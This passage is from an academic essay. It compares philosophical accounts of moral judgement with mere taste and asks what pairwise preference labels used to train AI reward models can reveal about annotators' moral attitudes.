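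Hare's "fanatic" causes a different problem. In the debt case, the fanatic is so convinced that debtors deserve harsh treatment that he would rather go to prison himself than see them let off. Someone might believe just as firmly that families should have no secrets. She would tell the parents about the pregnancy, and if she were pregnant herself, she would want her sister to tell them, however miserable it made her. In 1963 Hare conceded that such people could escape his argument.

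Hare later replied that a person making a moral decision must count her own ideals only as one person's desires among everyone else's. The believer in open families would get her way only if her desire were strong enough to outweigh all the desires it frustrated, and Hare thought nobody was ever likely to meet a fanatic whose desire was that strong. He may have shown that she reasons badly, but she clearly has a moral view about secrets. An account that denied this would fail Björnsson and McPherson's requirement not to exclude people who are plainly making moral judgements. The full exchange of roles therefore seems better suited to criticising moral attitudes than to identifying them.

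Particularists distrust general moral rules, but this doesn't by itself show that universality is unnecessary. A particularist may think that keeping a confidence is right in one family and cruel in another, and that no formula covers all the cases. She is rejecting generality, which Hare doesn't require. His principles can be as specific as anyone likes, and he can allow that a person judges an act wrong without being able to say which of its features make it so. The particularist disagrees with him only if she would judge two cases differently when they were alike in every respect, and few people would.

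Universalizability is very hard to test. No two real conversations are exactly alike, so an annotator who seems inconsistent can nearly always point to some difference between them. A researcher could write pairs of prompts that differ only in a name, or in which sibling has a secret, and see whether the annotator's choice changes. Even then, a change might show only that her answers vary from one occasion to the next.

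### Do people treat moral views differently from tastes?

Psychologists have studied whether ordinary people regard their moral views as more than tastes. In *The psychology of meta-ethics*, Goodwin and Darley (2008) gave 50 Princeton undergraduates 26 statements about facts, ethics, social conventions and taste. The ethical statements included the claim that robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is morally bad, and the statements of taste included the claim that Frank Sinatra was a better singer than Michael Bolton. Participants rated their agreement with each statement and marked it as true, false or an opinion. The experimenter then chose five statements each participant felt strongly about, told the participant that someone else disagreed, and asked whether the other person was surely mistaken or whether it was possible that neither was.

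A participant scored 3 on a statement if she called it true or false and thought the other person was mistaken, 1 if she called it an opinion and thought neither of them had to be mistaken, and 2 if her answers were mixed. A second experiment, with 76 students, replaced the question about truth with one about whether the statement could have a correct answer. The average scores were as follows.

| Type of statement | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
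|---|---|---|
| Fact | 2.91 | 2.70 |
| Ethics | 2.56 | 2.60 |
| Social convention | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| Taste | 1.34 | 1.43 |

Participants tended to agree more strongly with the ethical statements than with those about taste. When Goodwin and Darley adjusted for strength of agreement, ethics still scored well above taste, but in the first experiment the difference between ethics and convention was no longer statistically significant.

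Answers also differed greatly between moral issues, which the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 61% of participants called the statement about robbing a bank true. Only 2% said this of a statement that abortion is permissible and 8% of one about assisted death, although participants on average leaned towards agreeing with both. People can evidently hold a view on a moral question and still call it an opinion. Participants were also more likely to call statements of convention true (55%) than ethical ones (37%), mainly because of two statements about traffic rules. People who call a statement true may sometimes mean only that the rule is well established.

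Goodwin and Darley measured objectivity, which differs from universality. As they point out, someone can think that a standard applies to everyone without thinking it objectively true. They list Hare himself among the philosophers who deny that morality is objective, so a participant who shared all his views might have scored low on objectivity.

In a follow-up, *Why are some moral beliefs perceived to be more objective than others* (2012), the same researchers found that people treat beliefs about bad acts as more objective than beliefs about good ones. According to a summary by James Beebe, they also found that people rate a moral statement as more objective when they think others agree with it. The ratings may therefore partly measure how controversial an issue seems.

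Research on moral conviction comes closer to Hare's idea, because researchers ask people about universality directly. In *The Psychology of Moral Conviction*, Skitka, Hanson and colleagues (2021) argue that researchers should not decide in advance which issues are moral. They ask people how far their feelings about an issue are "connected to your core moral beliefs or convictions", usually on a five-point scale. Two people can give the same answer about abortion, one out of moral conviction and the other only because they want the option in case of an unwanted pregnancy.

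Skitka and colleagues report a meta-analysis by Morgan and Skitka covering 21 issues in three studies. The stronger people's moral conviction about an issue, the more they tended to see their position as objectively true (a correlation of 0.50) and as applying to everyone everywhere (0.44). These correlations are substantial for survey research, but the second leaves about four fifths of the variation in perceived universality unexplained. Skitka and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people decided faster whether everyone should do something after judging whether it was morally right or wrong than after judging whether it was pleasant.

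Other researchers doubt that such features distinguish morality as a separate category. The National Humanities Center's *Do People Actually Believe in Objective Moral Truths?* (2010) reports that experiments had repeatedly failed to confirm the traditional assumption that people overwhelmingly see morality as objective. Theriault and Young (2018) argue that the earlier studies did not justify generalising from the statements they used to morality as a whole, and that objectivity is not essential to morality. Results are also hard to compare because researchers use terms such as "objectivism" and "relativism" inconsistently, as Moss (2025) notes.

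An annotator who says that her preference should hold for everyone is somewhat more likely to have a moral attitude. She may still have one even if she calls her view an opinion.

### One score for every user

Researchers can't look for universality in the reward model. In the usual design, its score depends only on the prompt and the response, so the score doesn't vary with who supplied the labels, or with who is asking unless the prompt contains that information.

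Suppose 100 annotators compare a plain answer to a question about bread with the same answer decorated with emojis, and 70 choose the plain one. Each of the 70 would say that this is just her taste and that she doesn't mind if other people prefer emojis. If developers fit the reward model to these labels alone, the plain answer's reward is higher by the logarithm of 70/30, about 0.85. If they then train a language model on this reward with τ = 1, the odds of the plain answer relative to the decorated one rise by a factor of about 2.3 for every user, including those who like emojis. The preference may also spread to questions no annotator saw, because the reward model uses the same parameters for all prompts.

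An annotator who says "I like it better without emojis" is describing her own taste. When developers fit one function to everybody's labels, they remove the reference to the annotator, and the function applies the taste universally, though no annotator did. The function then has the form Hare required of moral judgments, since it contains no names and treats like cases alike. So a researcher who finds that a reward model gives lower scores to responses with emojis in every conversation can't conclude that any annotator thought people should avoid them.

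The pooled score can represent a view that nobody holds. If 50 annotators love emojis and 50 hate them, answers with and without emojis get equal scores, as though everyone were indifferent.

Every label counts equally, but Harsanyi's impartial average also depends on how much each person gains or loses, and a binary label records only which response someone chose. Suppose that each of the 70 annotators who chose the plain answer gains 1 unit from it, while each of the other 30 loses 4. The average is (70 × 1 − 30 × 4)/100, or −0.5, so an impartial person would choose the answer with emojis for this group, even though the reward model scores the plain answer higher.

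Developers can limit the problem by including users' tastes in the prompt or by fitting separate scores for different groups. They could also ask annotators to compare responses for a user who says they love emojis and cheerful messages. Most people who chose the plain answer about bread would probably switch. The annotator who objects to betraying the sister would still choose B, but the annotator who thinks nobody should ever use emojis wouldn't switch either.

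## Endorsement, guilt and resentment

The annotator who thinks nobody should ever use emojis wants the same rule for everyone, and the wine snob looks down on people who don't share his taste. But neither has to think that people who differ from them should feel guilty. Allan Gibbard, a leading expressivist, based his account of moral judgement on this difference. He held that a person who judges an act wrong endorses guilt in whoever did it and resentment in others. To endorse a feeling, norm or judgement is to accept it as one's own considered view, rather than merely feel inclined towards it.

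### Gibbard's account

Gibbard's *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), as quoted in Harold's *Can Expressivists Tell the Difference Between Beauty and Moral Goodness?* (2008), holds that an act is wrong exactly when it would be rational for the person who did it to feel guilt and for other people to feel resentment. This could be a theory about facts about what is rational. It becomes expressivist when Gibbard explains what people are doing when they think a feeling rational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism*, they are accepting norms that permit the feeling. Accepting a norm is a non-cognitive state, a tendency to act or feel in certain ways that a person is prepared to avow when people discuss what to do. Gibbard thought humans evolved the capacity to accept norms because it helped them coordinate through language.

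An annotator who judges it wrong to send the cheerful message about the sister's pregnancy accepts norms under which it makes sense for the user to feel guilty about sending it and for the sister to resent the user. The annotator need not feel resentment herself. Her norms can also allow for excuses. If the user didn't know the pregnancy was a secret, the annotator may think resentment would be out of place.

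People can also internalize a norm without accepting it. As Harold explains, someone who has internalized a norm tends to act and feel as it requires, sometimes without noticing, whereas someone who accepts it is conscious of doing so and will avow it in the right circumstances. The woman who learned as a child that divorce is wicked has internalized a norm against divorce but no longer accepts it. On Gibbard's account, she doesn't judge that she did wrong by leaving her marriage, even though she feels guilty. Gibbard can therefore say what it is to stand by an attitude without adding a further desire, which caused problems for Frankfurt's account. But he treats norm-acceptance as a basic state and doesn't analyse it in terms of other attitudes, so a critic can still ask what norm-acceptance is.

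In later work Gibbard wrote about plans instead. As Björnsson and McPherson describe this version, to think that John acted wrongly is to plan to resent him, and to plan to feel guilty if one were John. People can plan for situations they will never face, as when they decide what they would have done in an occupied country. The plans concern what to feel from a standpoint of full but impartial engagement. An annotator may feel very little when reading about strangers, but her moral judgment depends on what she plans to feel if the story fully absorbed her and she took nobody's side.

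The appeal to guilt and resentment separates moral judgement from several things that resemble it. If a neighbour asks you not to cut down a tree she likes looking at, but adds that she won't hold it against you if you do, she may want this badly, but she doesn't seem to think that cutting it down would be wrong. On Gibbard's account, this is because she has no plan to resent you. He can also describe someone who rejects morality altogether as thinking that guilt and resentment never make sense. The wine snob plans to feel contempt for people who drink sweet wine, but he doesn't plan to feel guilty if he ever comes to like it. The annotator who thinks response A will make the sister furious expects the user to regret sending it, which is different from thinking that guilt would be warranted.

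### Objections to the appeal to guilt

It is hard to describe guilt without mentioning wrongdoing. If guilt is the feeling of having done wrong, Gibbard has explained moral judgement in terms of moral judgement, much as Ayer did. He could define guilt differently, perhaps as a particular kind of unpleasant feeling, but then people might think it appropriate for reasons that have nothing to do with morality. Harold credits this objection to Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson. If a donor offered a hospital a fortune if people felt guilty about eating apples and resented others who ate them, someone might plan to have these feelings for the hospital's sake and still think that eating apples is innocent. Gibbard needs to count only reasons of the right kind, which concern the act and not the benefits of the feeling, and to identify them without calling them moral.

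Shaun Nichols objects that children judge acts to be wrong long before they have the concept of guilt. Gibbard replied that such children have "near-moral" concepts, and shifted some emphasis from guilt to outrage. Some adults have the concept but reject the feeling. Björnsson and McPherson mention Derek Parfit and T. M. Scanlon among the philosophers who have denied that guilt and resentment are appropriate responses to wrongdoing, yet both clearly had views about which acts are wrong. Blackburn adds that a person can oppose guilt on moral grounds.

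A defender of Gibbard could say that these people count as judging acts wrong because they mean to discuss the same thing as their neighbours, who do have the usual plans. The same reply covers cynics and people too depressed to care. But it fails if a whole community lacks the usual plans and still makes moral judgements.

### Merli's dilemma

Merli uses such communities against expressivists in general. His argument runs as follows.

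1. Expressivists explain moral disagreements as clashes between incompatible attitudes.
2. Many clashes of attitude are not moral disagreements, so expressivists have to specify which attitude moral judgements involve.
3. If they specify it loosely, for instance as disapproval, they let in the fan who boos her team, the critic who hates a film and the shopper who decides against a coat because of its price.
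4. If they specify it tightly enough to exclude these people, one can describe others who lack that attitude but still seem to be having a real moral dispute.
5. So no specification puts the line in the right place.

Expressivists can hardly deny the first two premises, and the example of the fan makes the third obvious. Merli supports the fourth by arguing that we don't use people's non-cognitive states to decide whether they have moral concepts.

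Merli borrows his method from the expressivists themselves. Hare imagined missionaries who meet a society of cannibals. The cannibals use one of their words to commend things, much as we use "good", but they apply it to acts of violence and cruelty. Hare thought the missionaries should translate the word as "good" and conclude that they and the cannibals disagree about which acts are good. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons later devised subtler examples, known as moral twin earth, against the view that a particular kind of fact settles what "wrong" means. People on the imagined planet use "wrong" to criticise and guide conduct just as we do, but a different kind of fact governs their use of it. We still seem to disagree with them about morality. Merli changes the attitude instead and keeps everything else the same.

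Björnsson and McPherson apply his method to Gibbard. They describe a society that uses the word "wrong" for nearly the same acts as we do. The word has the same role in criticism and is used in the same controversies, but members of this society associate wrongdoing with shame and contempt, whereas we associate it with guilt and resentment. Someone there who reveals a sister's secret to their parents feels ashamed, and the neighbours despise them for it. If a visitor from our society tells the neighbours that this wasn't wrong, because parents have a right to know, the visitor and the neighbours seem to be having a moral argument. But if judging an act wrong just is planning for guilt and resentment, the neighbours have made no judgement of wrongness for the visitor to reject.

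The example requires only that guilt in one society be too loosely connected with wrongness to be part of the meaning of "wrong", not that guilt be unknown there. That seems possible, even if one doubts that two societies could differ in this way and in nothing else. The example is therefore a good objection to Gibbard's formula as a definition, but among people like us, planning to resent someone may still be good evidence of thinking that they did wrong.

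A natural repair is to replace guilt and resentment with any plan to punish or sanction. Björnsson and McPherson answer by imagining a society whose members don't care about sanctions and plan to prevent wrong acts instead. If a brother is about to betray a confidence, they make sure he realises what he is doing, ask him to think about how it will affect his sister, and remind him that people will stop confiding in him. They seem to agree with us that the betrayal is wrong but disagree about how to deal with wrongdoers.

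In *Ruling Passions*, Blackburn loosens the account further. He allows that people may show an ethic through disdain, or even through "colourless administrative controls on conduct". Since people can also disdain bad wine, he has to say which cases of disdain count as ethical, and he suggests it is those that developed out of some more basic attitude. But when we ask whether people on another planet disagree with us about betrayal, we don't seem to need to know how their attitudes arose.

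Antti Kauppinen gave a more exact account of origins in 2010, defining moral disapproval as the kind that characteristically results from imagining how other people would react. The judge simulates the anger, gratitude or disgust that an unbiased and informed person would feel in the place of those affected by the act, or as a spectator if it affects nobody directly. The imagined person must also be someone whose advice the judge would be disposed to take. Being unbiased matters because empathy favours some people over others. Critics such as Jesse Prinz argue from this partiality that empathy explains little about moral judgement. Kauppinen replies in *Empathy, Emotion Regulation, and Moral Judgment* (2013) that people can regulate their empathic reactions by reference to an ideal perspective.

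His definition excludes the sports fan, whose booing doesn't come from imagining how an impartial person would feel in the goalkeeper's place. Because it says "characteristically", it also allows for a few people who reach their verdicts differently. So Björnsson and McPherson again describe a whole society, whose members decide what is wrong in Hare's way, by putting themselves in everyone's place and weighing preferences, without simulating emotions. They are averse to the same kinds of act as we are, and disposed to the same anger and guilt. It would be strange to say that we could not disagree with them about whether betraying a secret is wrong.

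### Do cognitivists have the same problem?

Cognitivists also have to say what makes a judgement moral, and Köhler (2014) argues in *Beyond Frege-Geach* that they face the same dilemma as expressivists in doing so. His argument is about normative judgement in general, including judgements about what one has reason to do, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies it to moral belief.

Expressivists can say that moral disapproval is an attitude of its own kind, but this tells us little and leaves naturalists wondering how it fits into psychology. Or they can identify it with a familiar attitude, such as a certain sort of desire, but then a competent speaker can always grant that a person has the desire and still ask whether the person is really judging the act wrong. Cognitivists have the same two options for the content of moral beliefs. They can say that such beliefs concern moral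 facts of a special kind, or they can identify moral facts with ordinary ones, such as facts about happiness. If they identify them with facts about happiness, a speaker can grant that an act reduces happiness and still ask whether it is wrong.

Cognitivists have developed replies to this, and Köhler thinks expressivists can borrow them. One is that a question can seem open even when the two things are identical. Before anyone knew the chemistry of water, a competent speaker could have wondered whether water was H₂O. Another is that an analysis can be true without being obvious, just as people follow rules of grammar that they couldn't state. To find such an analysis, philosophers collect commonplaces about moral judgement, such as that people who judge an act wrong tend to avoid it, to be angry with those who do it and to feel guilty if they do it themselves. They then look for the mental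 state that best fits these commonplaces as a whole. Köhler thinks expressivists could use the same method to describe a moral attitude of its own kind.

He also thinks that Merli's planets may be less of a threat to expressivists than the original ones are to cognitivists. Many philosophers of mind hold that pain is a particular brain state in humans and could be a different physical state in other creatures. In the same way, one attitude might play the role of moral judgement in us and another in the people who feel shame and contempt, though expressivists would then have to say what that role is.

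Köhler shows that the dilemma is no reason to prefer cognitivism. That leaves open how to recognise moral disapproval, and whether expressivism has other problems that cognitivism avoids. Shiller, in *The Problem of Other Attitudes*, points out that people have moral hopes and wishes as well as judgements. The user might send the message and then hope that it was the right thing to do. A cognitivist can treat this as an ordinary hope with a moral content. An expressivist can't simply reuse the account of disapproval, because hoping and wishing don't motivate people in the same way. Someone who wishes it were permissible to pay a ransom may be no more inclined to pay it. Expressivists therefore need to explain each of these states and what makes them all moral. This is a serious gap in the theory, but one can investigate how disapproving differs from disliking without filling it first.

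### Five features of judging an act wrong

Björnsson and McPherson agree that the problem is general. In their view, when we decide whether people are making moral judgements, we consider what those people believe and what they are disposed to feel and do, and we tolerate a difference on one point if enough else is similar. To explain why these similarities matter, they develop Blackburn's 1991 remark that we count people with unusual attitudes as having ethical views because we need to be able to argue with them or campaign against them.

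Björnsson and McPherson start from ordinary, fully developed cases, which they call paradigmatic wrongness-judgements, and find five features. The annotator who disapproves of response A can illustrate them. She is *averse* to the act: other things being equal, she would prefer that the user not send the message. She also *accepts* the judgement. An act can seem wrong to a person who judges that it isn't, which Björnsson and McPherson compare to an oar in water that seems bent to someone who believes it is straight. What they call personal-level acceptance is the same as endorsement. She is also ready to *engage* with other judges, in that she treats her reasons as reasons for them too and will argue with someone who rejects her conclusion.

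A theatre critic who thinks that an actor ruined a play may have all three of these features. The other two features distinguish judgements of wrongness. Such judgements have particular *grounds*. The judge believes that someone intentionally harmed other people, or risked harming them or something they care about, or crossed a boundary that is central to sustaining cooperation. Betraying a confidence can both harm someone and cross such a boundary. These boundaries may look odd to outsiders. For example, people who believe that a god will punish the whole community for one member's impurity will see private impurity as a threat to everyone.

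The last feature is *social hostility*. In its mild form, the annotator would avoid relying on the user or stop doing them small kindnesses. In its extreme forms, people ostracise or attack wrongdoers. The hostility is often conditional, so she would think less of the user unless they apologised, and would let them know. She is also disposed to some hostility towards onlookers who see nothing wrong, as in the higher steps of Blackburn's series. Gibbard's judge thinks that hostile feelings are warranted, whereas Björnsson and McPherson's judge is disposed to have them.

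Björnsson and McPherson suggest that these features occur together because each tends to sustain the others, and that human psychology adapted in this way to the needs of cooperation. Hostility is dangerous to provoke, so people avoid acts that provoke it. Showing hostility is also risky, but less so when bystanders share it, which is a reason to direct it at indifferent bystanders too. Hostility is most useful when the acts that trigger it are harmful or threaten cooperation. People who feel guilty show others that they have internalized the rules, which calms the hostility. People who are averse to wrong acts are more reliable partners. Since it is often unclear what cooperation requires, people need to reason about it together and act on their conclusions.

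On this view, we also have a practical reason to count imperfect cases as moral judgements. When we treat someone as making a moral judgement, we expect to be able to exchange reasons with them, and doing so may bring people's attitudes closer together. It therefore makes sense to include anyone whose attitudes are close enough to ours for moral argument to influence them. We readily include the society that feels shame and contempt. We exclude Philippa Foot's imagined character who thinks it fundamentally good to clasp one's hands three times a day, whatever the consequences, because none of our arguments would persuade him. We are less sure about cases in between, such as a group that thinks harming people is wrong only if the victims belong to a religious elite. It is hard to know whether its members have a terrible moral view or no moral view at all.

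That leaves people who don't seem open to persuasion, such as a former activist who is now too listless to care about the injustices she still condemns. Björnsson and McPherson compare such people's judgements to objects that have a function. The activist's judgement is like a wrecked car, which is still a car. A small child's is like a car on the assembly line that has no steering wheel yet, which is also a car. The judgement of a psychopath who joins in moral discussion is like an artificial heart, which more or less counts as a heart because its makers meant it to do a heart's work. The comparison also explains why we find it easier to credit one unmoved person with moral judgements than a whole planet of people whom nothing has ever moved, because the judgements on that planet are not damaged or unfinished versions of anything.

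This answers Merli but gives up something expressivists used to assume. Björnsson and McPherson accept that the parties to a moral disagreement need not share any one type of non-cognitive attitude, and that some judgements count as moral mainly because of their grounds. They still call the view non-cognitivist, because a practical function unifies the features. They even think the problem now favours their side, because cognitivists who reject relativism will struggle to explain why differences in what people believe matter so little to us. That seems too optimistic while the story about cooperation remains, as they say, a largely armchair conjecture that needs empirical work. The story is also hard to refute, because it predicts clear verdicts about clear cases and uncertain verdicts about the rest. But even without the evolutionary explanation, the list is persuasive as a description of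 what usually accompanies a judgement of wrongness. Its items can serve as marks of a moral attitude, dispositions whose presence makes it more likely that an attitude is moral, even if none is indispensable.

### Moral and aesthetic attitudes

Björnsson and McPherson think that aesthetic judgements differ from moral judgements in two ways. They rest on how things look, sound or strike us when we contemplate them, and they mostly dispose people to choose and recommend things, such as films to see or artists to support. Hostility towards people with bad taste is harder to sustain, because their taste seldom upsets the expectations on which cooperation depends.

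Harold instead locates the difference in how attitudes respond when a person comes to disapprove of them. He imagines two people, Adam and Betty. Adam condemns all torture, but he also thinks it wrong to keep an absolute condemnation when adhering to it would have worse consequences. He then becomes convinced that torture sometimes has better consequences than the alternatives. Betty thinks John Ogilby a better writer than Milton. After reading David Hume's essay on taste, she comes to believe that a good reader would share the experts' view, and the experts all prefer Milton. Both now disapprove of one of their attitudes. Harold thinks that Adam ought to give up his condemnation, but that Betty may go on admiring Ogilby. He calls attitudes like Adam's compliant and attitudes like Betty's recalcitrant.

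He attributes the difference to the role of experience. People can condemn torture they have never witnessed, but someone who has never heard Wagner's operas is in no position to call them musically worthless. A friend's word may be reason enough to think a painting beautiful until one sees it and finds it ugly. In the same way, Betty's experience of reading Ogilby takes precedence over her theories about good readers.

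The direction of Harold's rule is doubtful. Many people who learn that a principle permits torture take this as a reason to doubt the principle. Huckleberry Finn believed it was wrong to help a runaway slave but helped Jim anyway, and few readers think his sympathy should have given way to this belief. Harold's claim that people can tolerate aesthetic conflicts more easily than moral ones is more plausible. Adam has to resolve his conflict, even if he does so by dropping his principle, while Betty can enjoy Ogilby for the rest of her life and feel slightly embarrassed about it.

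Even so, the test cannot isolate moral attitudes, because prudential ones also pass it. A man who decides that his fear of flying is foolish has reason to stop treating flights as dangerous. Harold tentatively adds that a moral attitude, unlike a prudential one, permits the inference that everyone ought to share it, and he allows that emotions may help to draw further distinctions. He also accepts that two people can use the same word for different attitudes. If Colin and Debbie both come to think that they ought to find a poem by Coleridge sentimental, Colin may feel pressure to change his opinion of the poem, but Debbie may not. The attitude might then be moral for him and aesthetic for her.

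### The features applied to particular people

The table applies the five features to several people whom other accounts found difficult.

| Person | Aversion | Endorsement | Engagement | Grounds in harm or cooperation | Social hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan who boos her team | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | No | Little |
| Wine snob | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Annotator who only applies the privacy rule | No | No | No | In the rule, not in her own view | No |
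| Woman who feels guilty about her divorce | Some | No | No | Perhaps | Guilt only |
| Listless former activist | No | Yes | Some | Yes | No |
| Member of the society that feels shame and contempt | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Believer in families without secrets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The wine snob has all the higher-order attitudes and lacks only the right grounds here. If he came to believe that sweet wine was ruining the village's harvest, his contempt would begin to look moral. The believer in families without secrets, who escaped Hare's argument, has every feature, including the right grounds, because she thinks secrecy damages the trust families depend on.

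The grounds of an objection are not enough by themselves to show that it is moral. Someone may notice that an act is harmful and not mind, or may record the harm because a rule tells her to. The grounds are much stronger evidence of a moral attitude when the person endorses the objection. Hostility helps to distinguish a moral objection from a prudential one, but its absence is weaker evidence, since people can be forgiving, tired or opposed to blame on principle. An annotator who objects to response A because it betrays the sister, and who stands by that objection when she is calm, probably judges it wrong even if she would never hold it against the user.

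## What a choice between two responses can show

A researcher with a file of preference labels usually can't ask the annotators what they think of people who chose differently, or whether they would feel guilty about sending response A. For each comparison, she has only a prompt, two responses and a record of which one the annotator chose. There is a short argument that this is too little to reveal a moral attitude.

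1. A moral attitude differs from a mere liking in dispositions that go beyond favouring one option.
2. A label records only which of two options the annotator favoured.
3. People who have those dispositions and people who lack them can make the same choice.

A label alone does not show that the annotator expressed a moral attitude, though she and most other annotators may have had one.

### Testing the premises

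Blackburn, Hare and Gibbard disagree about which dispositions make an attitude moral, but none of them thinks that favouring one thing over another is enough. The argument relies only on that agreement. A critic might reply that only the subject matters, so anyone who favours an honest response over a dishonest one has a moral attitude, whatever else she is disposed to do. On that view, the annotator who applies the privacy rule has a moral attitude to privacy even if she thinks the rule is silly. The view would also be of little help to the researcher, because the label doesn't record whether the annotator favoured honesty, privacy or something else.

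Developers usually train on binary labels, each of which conveys at most one bit of information, as Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*. Some datasets also record how strongly the annotator preferred a response, but a strong preference need not be a moral one. An annotator may detest exclamation marks and only mildly disapprove of a small breach of confidence.

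People can make the same choice with or without a moral attitude, so a choice doesn't prove that someone holds the attitude, but it can still be evidence. Suppose that 20 of 100 annotators disapprove of betraying confidences, and that 19 of them choose response B. Of the other 80, 48 choose B for other reasons. If a researcher picks one of the 67 people who chose B at random, the chance that this person disapproves is 19/67, or about 28%. The chance for a random annotator is 20%, so choosing B is only weak evidence of disapproval.

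Many labels from one person can provide more evidence than a single label. Suppose that, in pairs of this kind, people who disapprove choose the more discreet response 95% of the time and everyone else chooses it 60% of the time, independently in each pair. If an annotator sees ten such pairs and chooses the more discreet response every time, the probability that she disapproves rises from 20% to 96%.

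The calculation seems to refute the argument only because it treats the other 80 annotators alike. Suppose that 20 of them conscientiously apply a privacy rule they don't care about, and so also choose the discreet response 95% of the time. The probability after ten labels is then only 49%, and no number of more such labels can raise it above 50%. Repetition rules out people whose choices vary, including any who have no genuine preference, which is common according to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026). But it can't distinguish between people who reliably choose the same response for different reasons.

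A researcher can learn more if she chooses the pairs herself. When the company reverses its privacy rule, the annotator who only applies rules will switch choices, and the one who disapproves may resist. The researcher could also write comparisons about attitudes. For example, a user might ask whether a friend who enjoys passing on secrets simply has different tastes, and the annotator would choose between "yes, people differ" and "no, your friend ought to mind". Someone may choose the second answer only because it is better written, but people can also answer a questionnaire carelessly. Well-designed comparisons can therefore provide evidence of a moral attitude. The argument applies to the comparisons that developers ordinarily collect, in which people with and without the attitude often have no reason to choose differently.

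Those comparisons leave two things open: which feature of the responses moved the annotator, and in what manner she favoured it.

### Which feature moved the choice

Suppose an annotator compares two answers to each of three questions: whether a medicine has side effects, whether a poem is any good, and whether a business plan will work. Each time, one answer is honest and neatly formatted, and the other is dishonest and unformatted. She chooses the honest, formatted answer all three times.

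A developer fits a simple reward model that gives *h* points for honesty and *f* points for formatting. In every pair, the chosen answer scores *h* + *f* points higher than the other, so the labels constrain only the sum. For three models with the same sum, the table shows the probability that the honest answer is chosen, first in the pairs the annotator saw and then in a new pair where the dishonest answer has the formatting.

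| Weights | Each of the three pairs she saw | Honest and unformatted against dishonest and formatted |
|---|---|---|
| *h* = 3, *f* = 0 | 95% | 95% |
| *h* = 0, *f* = 3 | 95% | 5% |
| *h* = 1.5, *f* = 1.5 | 95% | 50% |

The three models fit the labels equally well, but each makes a different prediction for the new pair. A million more labels would not help distinguish the models if honesty and formatting still always occurred together.

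In a robotics example from Hwang and colleagues, someone wants a robot arm to pick up boxes large enough to store toys, and every comparison pairs a large red box with a small blue one. A reward model can fit these choices perfectly by scoring colour, and then favour a small red box over a large blue one.

In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of design to test what language models infer from ambiguous choices. They showed nine models 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user. For instance, the user might always choose a formally worded option that avoided harm over an informally worded one that promoted justice. They then swapped the styles and asked the models which option the user would choose. On average, the models predicted the choice that matched the user's value 30% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Explicit instructions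 to follow the value helped somewhat, but the models stayed below chance.

The user's earlier choices fitted both the style and the value, so the models were not strictly wrong about the user when they favoured the style, as they usually did. The models learned from examples in a prompt, so reward models trained on labels might behave differently.

Developers can separate the effects of two features by collecting pairs in which the responses differ in one feature but not the other, but they also have to consider who sees which pairs. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes the problem of a hidden trait, such as expertise, that affects both what people ask and what they prefer. Suppose doctors ask most of the medical questions on a site and like blunt answers on every subject. A researcher who doesn't know who asked each question might conclude that people want bluntness about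 medicine in particular.

An annotator may also care about a feature and overlook it. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, represents this by writing the log odds of a choice as

η + βΔ

Here Δ is the difference in value that the annotator would find on full reflection, β is how much attention she gives it, and η is any default tendency, such as a leaning towards familiar formats. If η is zero, a difference of 4 that she barely notices (β = 0.1) and a difference of 0.4 that she sees clearly (β = 1) both give log odds of 0.4, or a 60% chance of choosing the better response. The large difference might be a subtle lie about a medicine, and the small one a slightly clumsy sentence. So people may care a lot about honesty even when it has little effect on their choices.

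Xing proves that no number of labels can separate attention, defaults and value without further assumptions. Response times may help a little. In an experiment that Xing reanalysed, 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They averaged 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. But an annotator who misses a lie will presumably take as long as she would over a real tie.

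### How the annotator favoured it

Suppose a researcher has solved these problems and knows that honesty influenced two annotators' choices equally. One of them likes honest responses much as she likes dry humour. She finds them refreshing and doesn't mind if other people prefer flattery. The other thinks it wrong to deceive people who ask for the truth. She would object to a colleague who was happy with the flattering response, and would feel guilty if she had written it. If both give honesty a weight of 3 and weigh everything else the same way, the Bradley–Terry formula assigns them the same probabilities in every comparison, and their labels could be identical.

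An annotator's choices when honesty has serious drawbacks don't reliably show whether she thinks honesty is morally required or merely likes it. Some people who think it is required would still choose the honest response, but many moral views allow exceptions, and such a person might well choose a response that contains a lie if the lie would save someone's life. Someone with a strong taste for candour may also choose the honest response despite considerable drawbacks.

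As with emojis, changing what the user wants is more informative. Suppose a user writes that he only wants to hear that his poem is brilliant. An annotator who merely likes honesty may choose the flattering response because the user doesn't share her taste, while one who thinks deception is wrong is more likely to choose the honest response. Even then, she might decide that praise doesn't deceive someone who has asked for it. Another annotator might choose the honest response only because he expects a flattered user to embarrass himself at a public reading.

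Ashkinaze and colleagues recognise that deep values involve more than their subject matter. They define them partly by Frankfurt's second-order desires, and expect people who disagree about them to feel that one side is at fault. Participants given these definitions could usually tell deep values from shallow preferences. But in the benchmark itself, the researchers classify a user's preference as a deep value because it concerns something like justice. A user who simply liked fair procedures, and didn't mind if other people didn't, could have made the same choices. The benchmark therefore tests whether models identify the feature the user favours, but doesn't show whether the user holds it as a deep value or merely likes it.

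### When both responses are wrong

A choice between two responses shows which one an annotator prefers, but not whether she disapproves of either. Suppose a user wants to announce their sister's pregnancy to her whole school, and both responses are announcements ready to post, one crude and one tasteful. An annotator who thinks it wrong to write either still has to choose, and she chooses the tasteful one, as does an annotator who finds both delightful.

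Nothing in the likelihood can separate these two annotators, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the scores. If a developer adds a constant *c* to both scores, the difference stays the same:

(r_A + c) − (r_B + c) = r_A − r_B

The constant can be different for every prompt, because annotators compare only responses to the same prompt. The developer could subtract 10 from the score of every response about the school announcement and add 10 to that of every response about bread without changing the probability of any label in the dataset.

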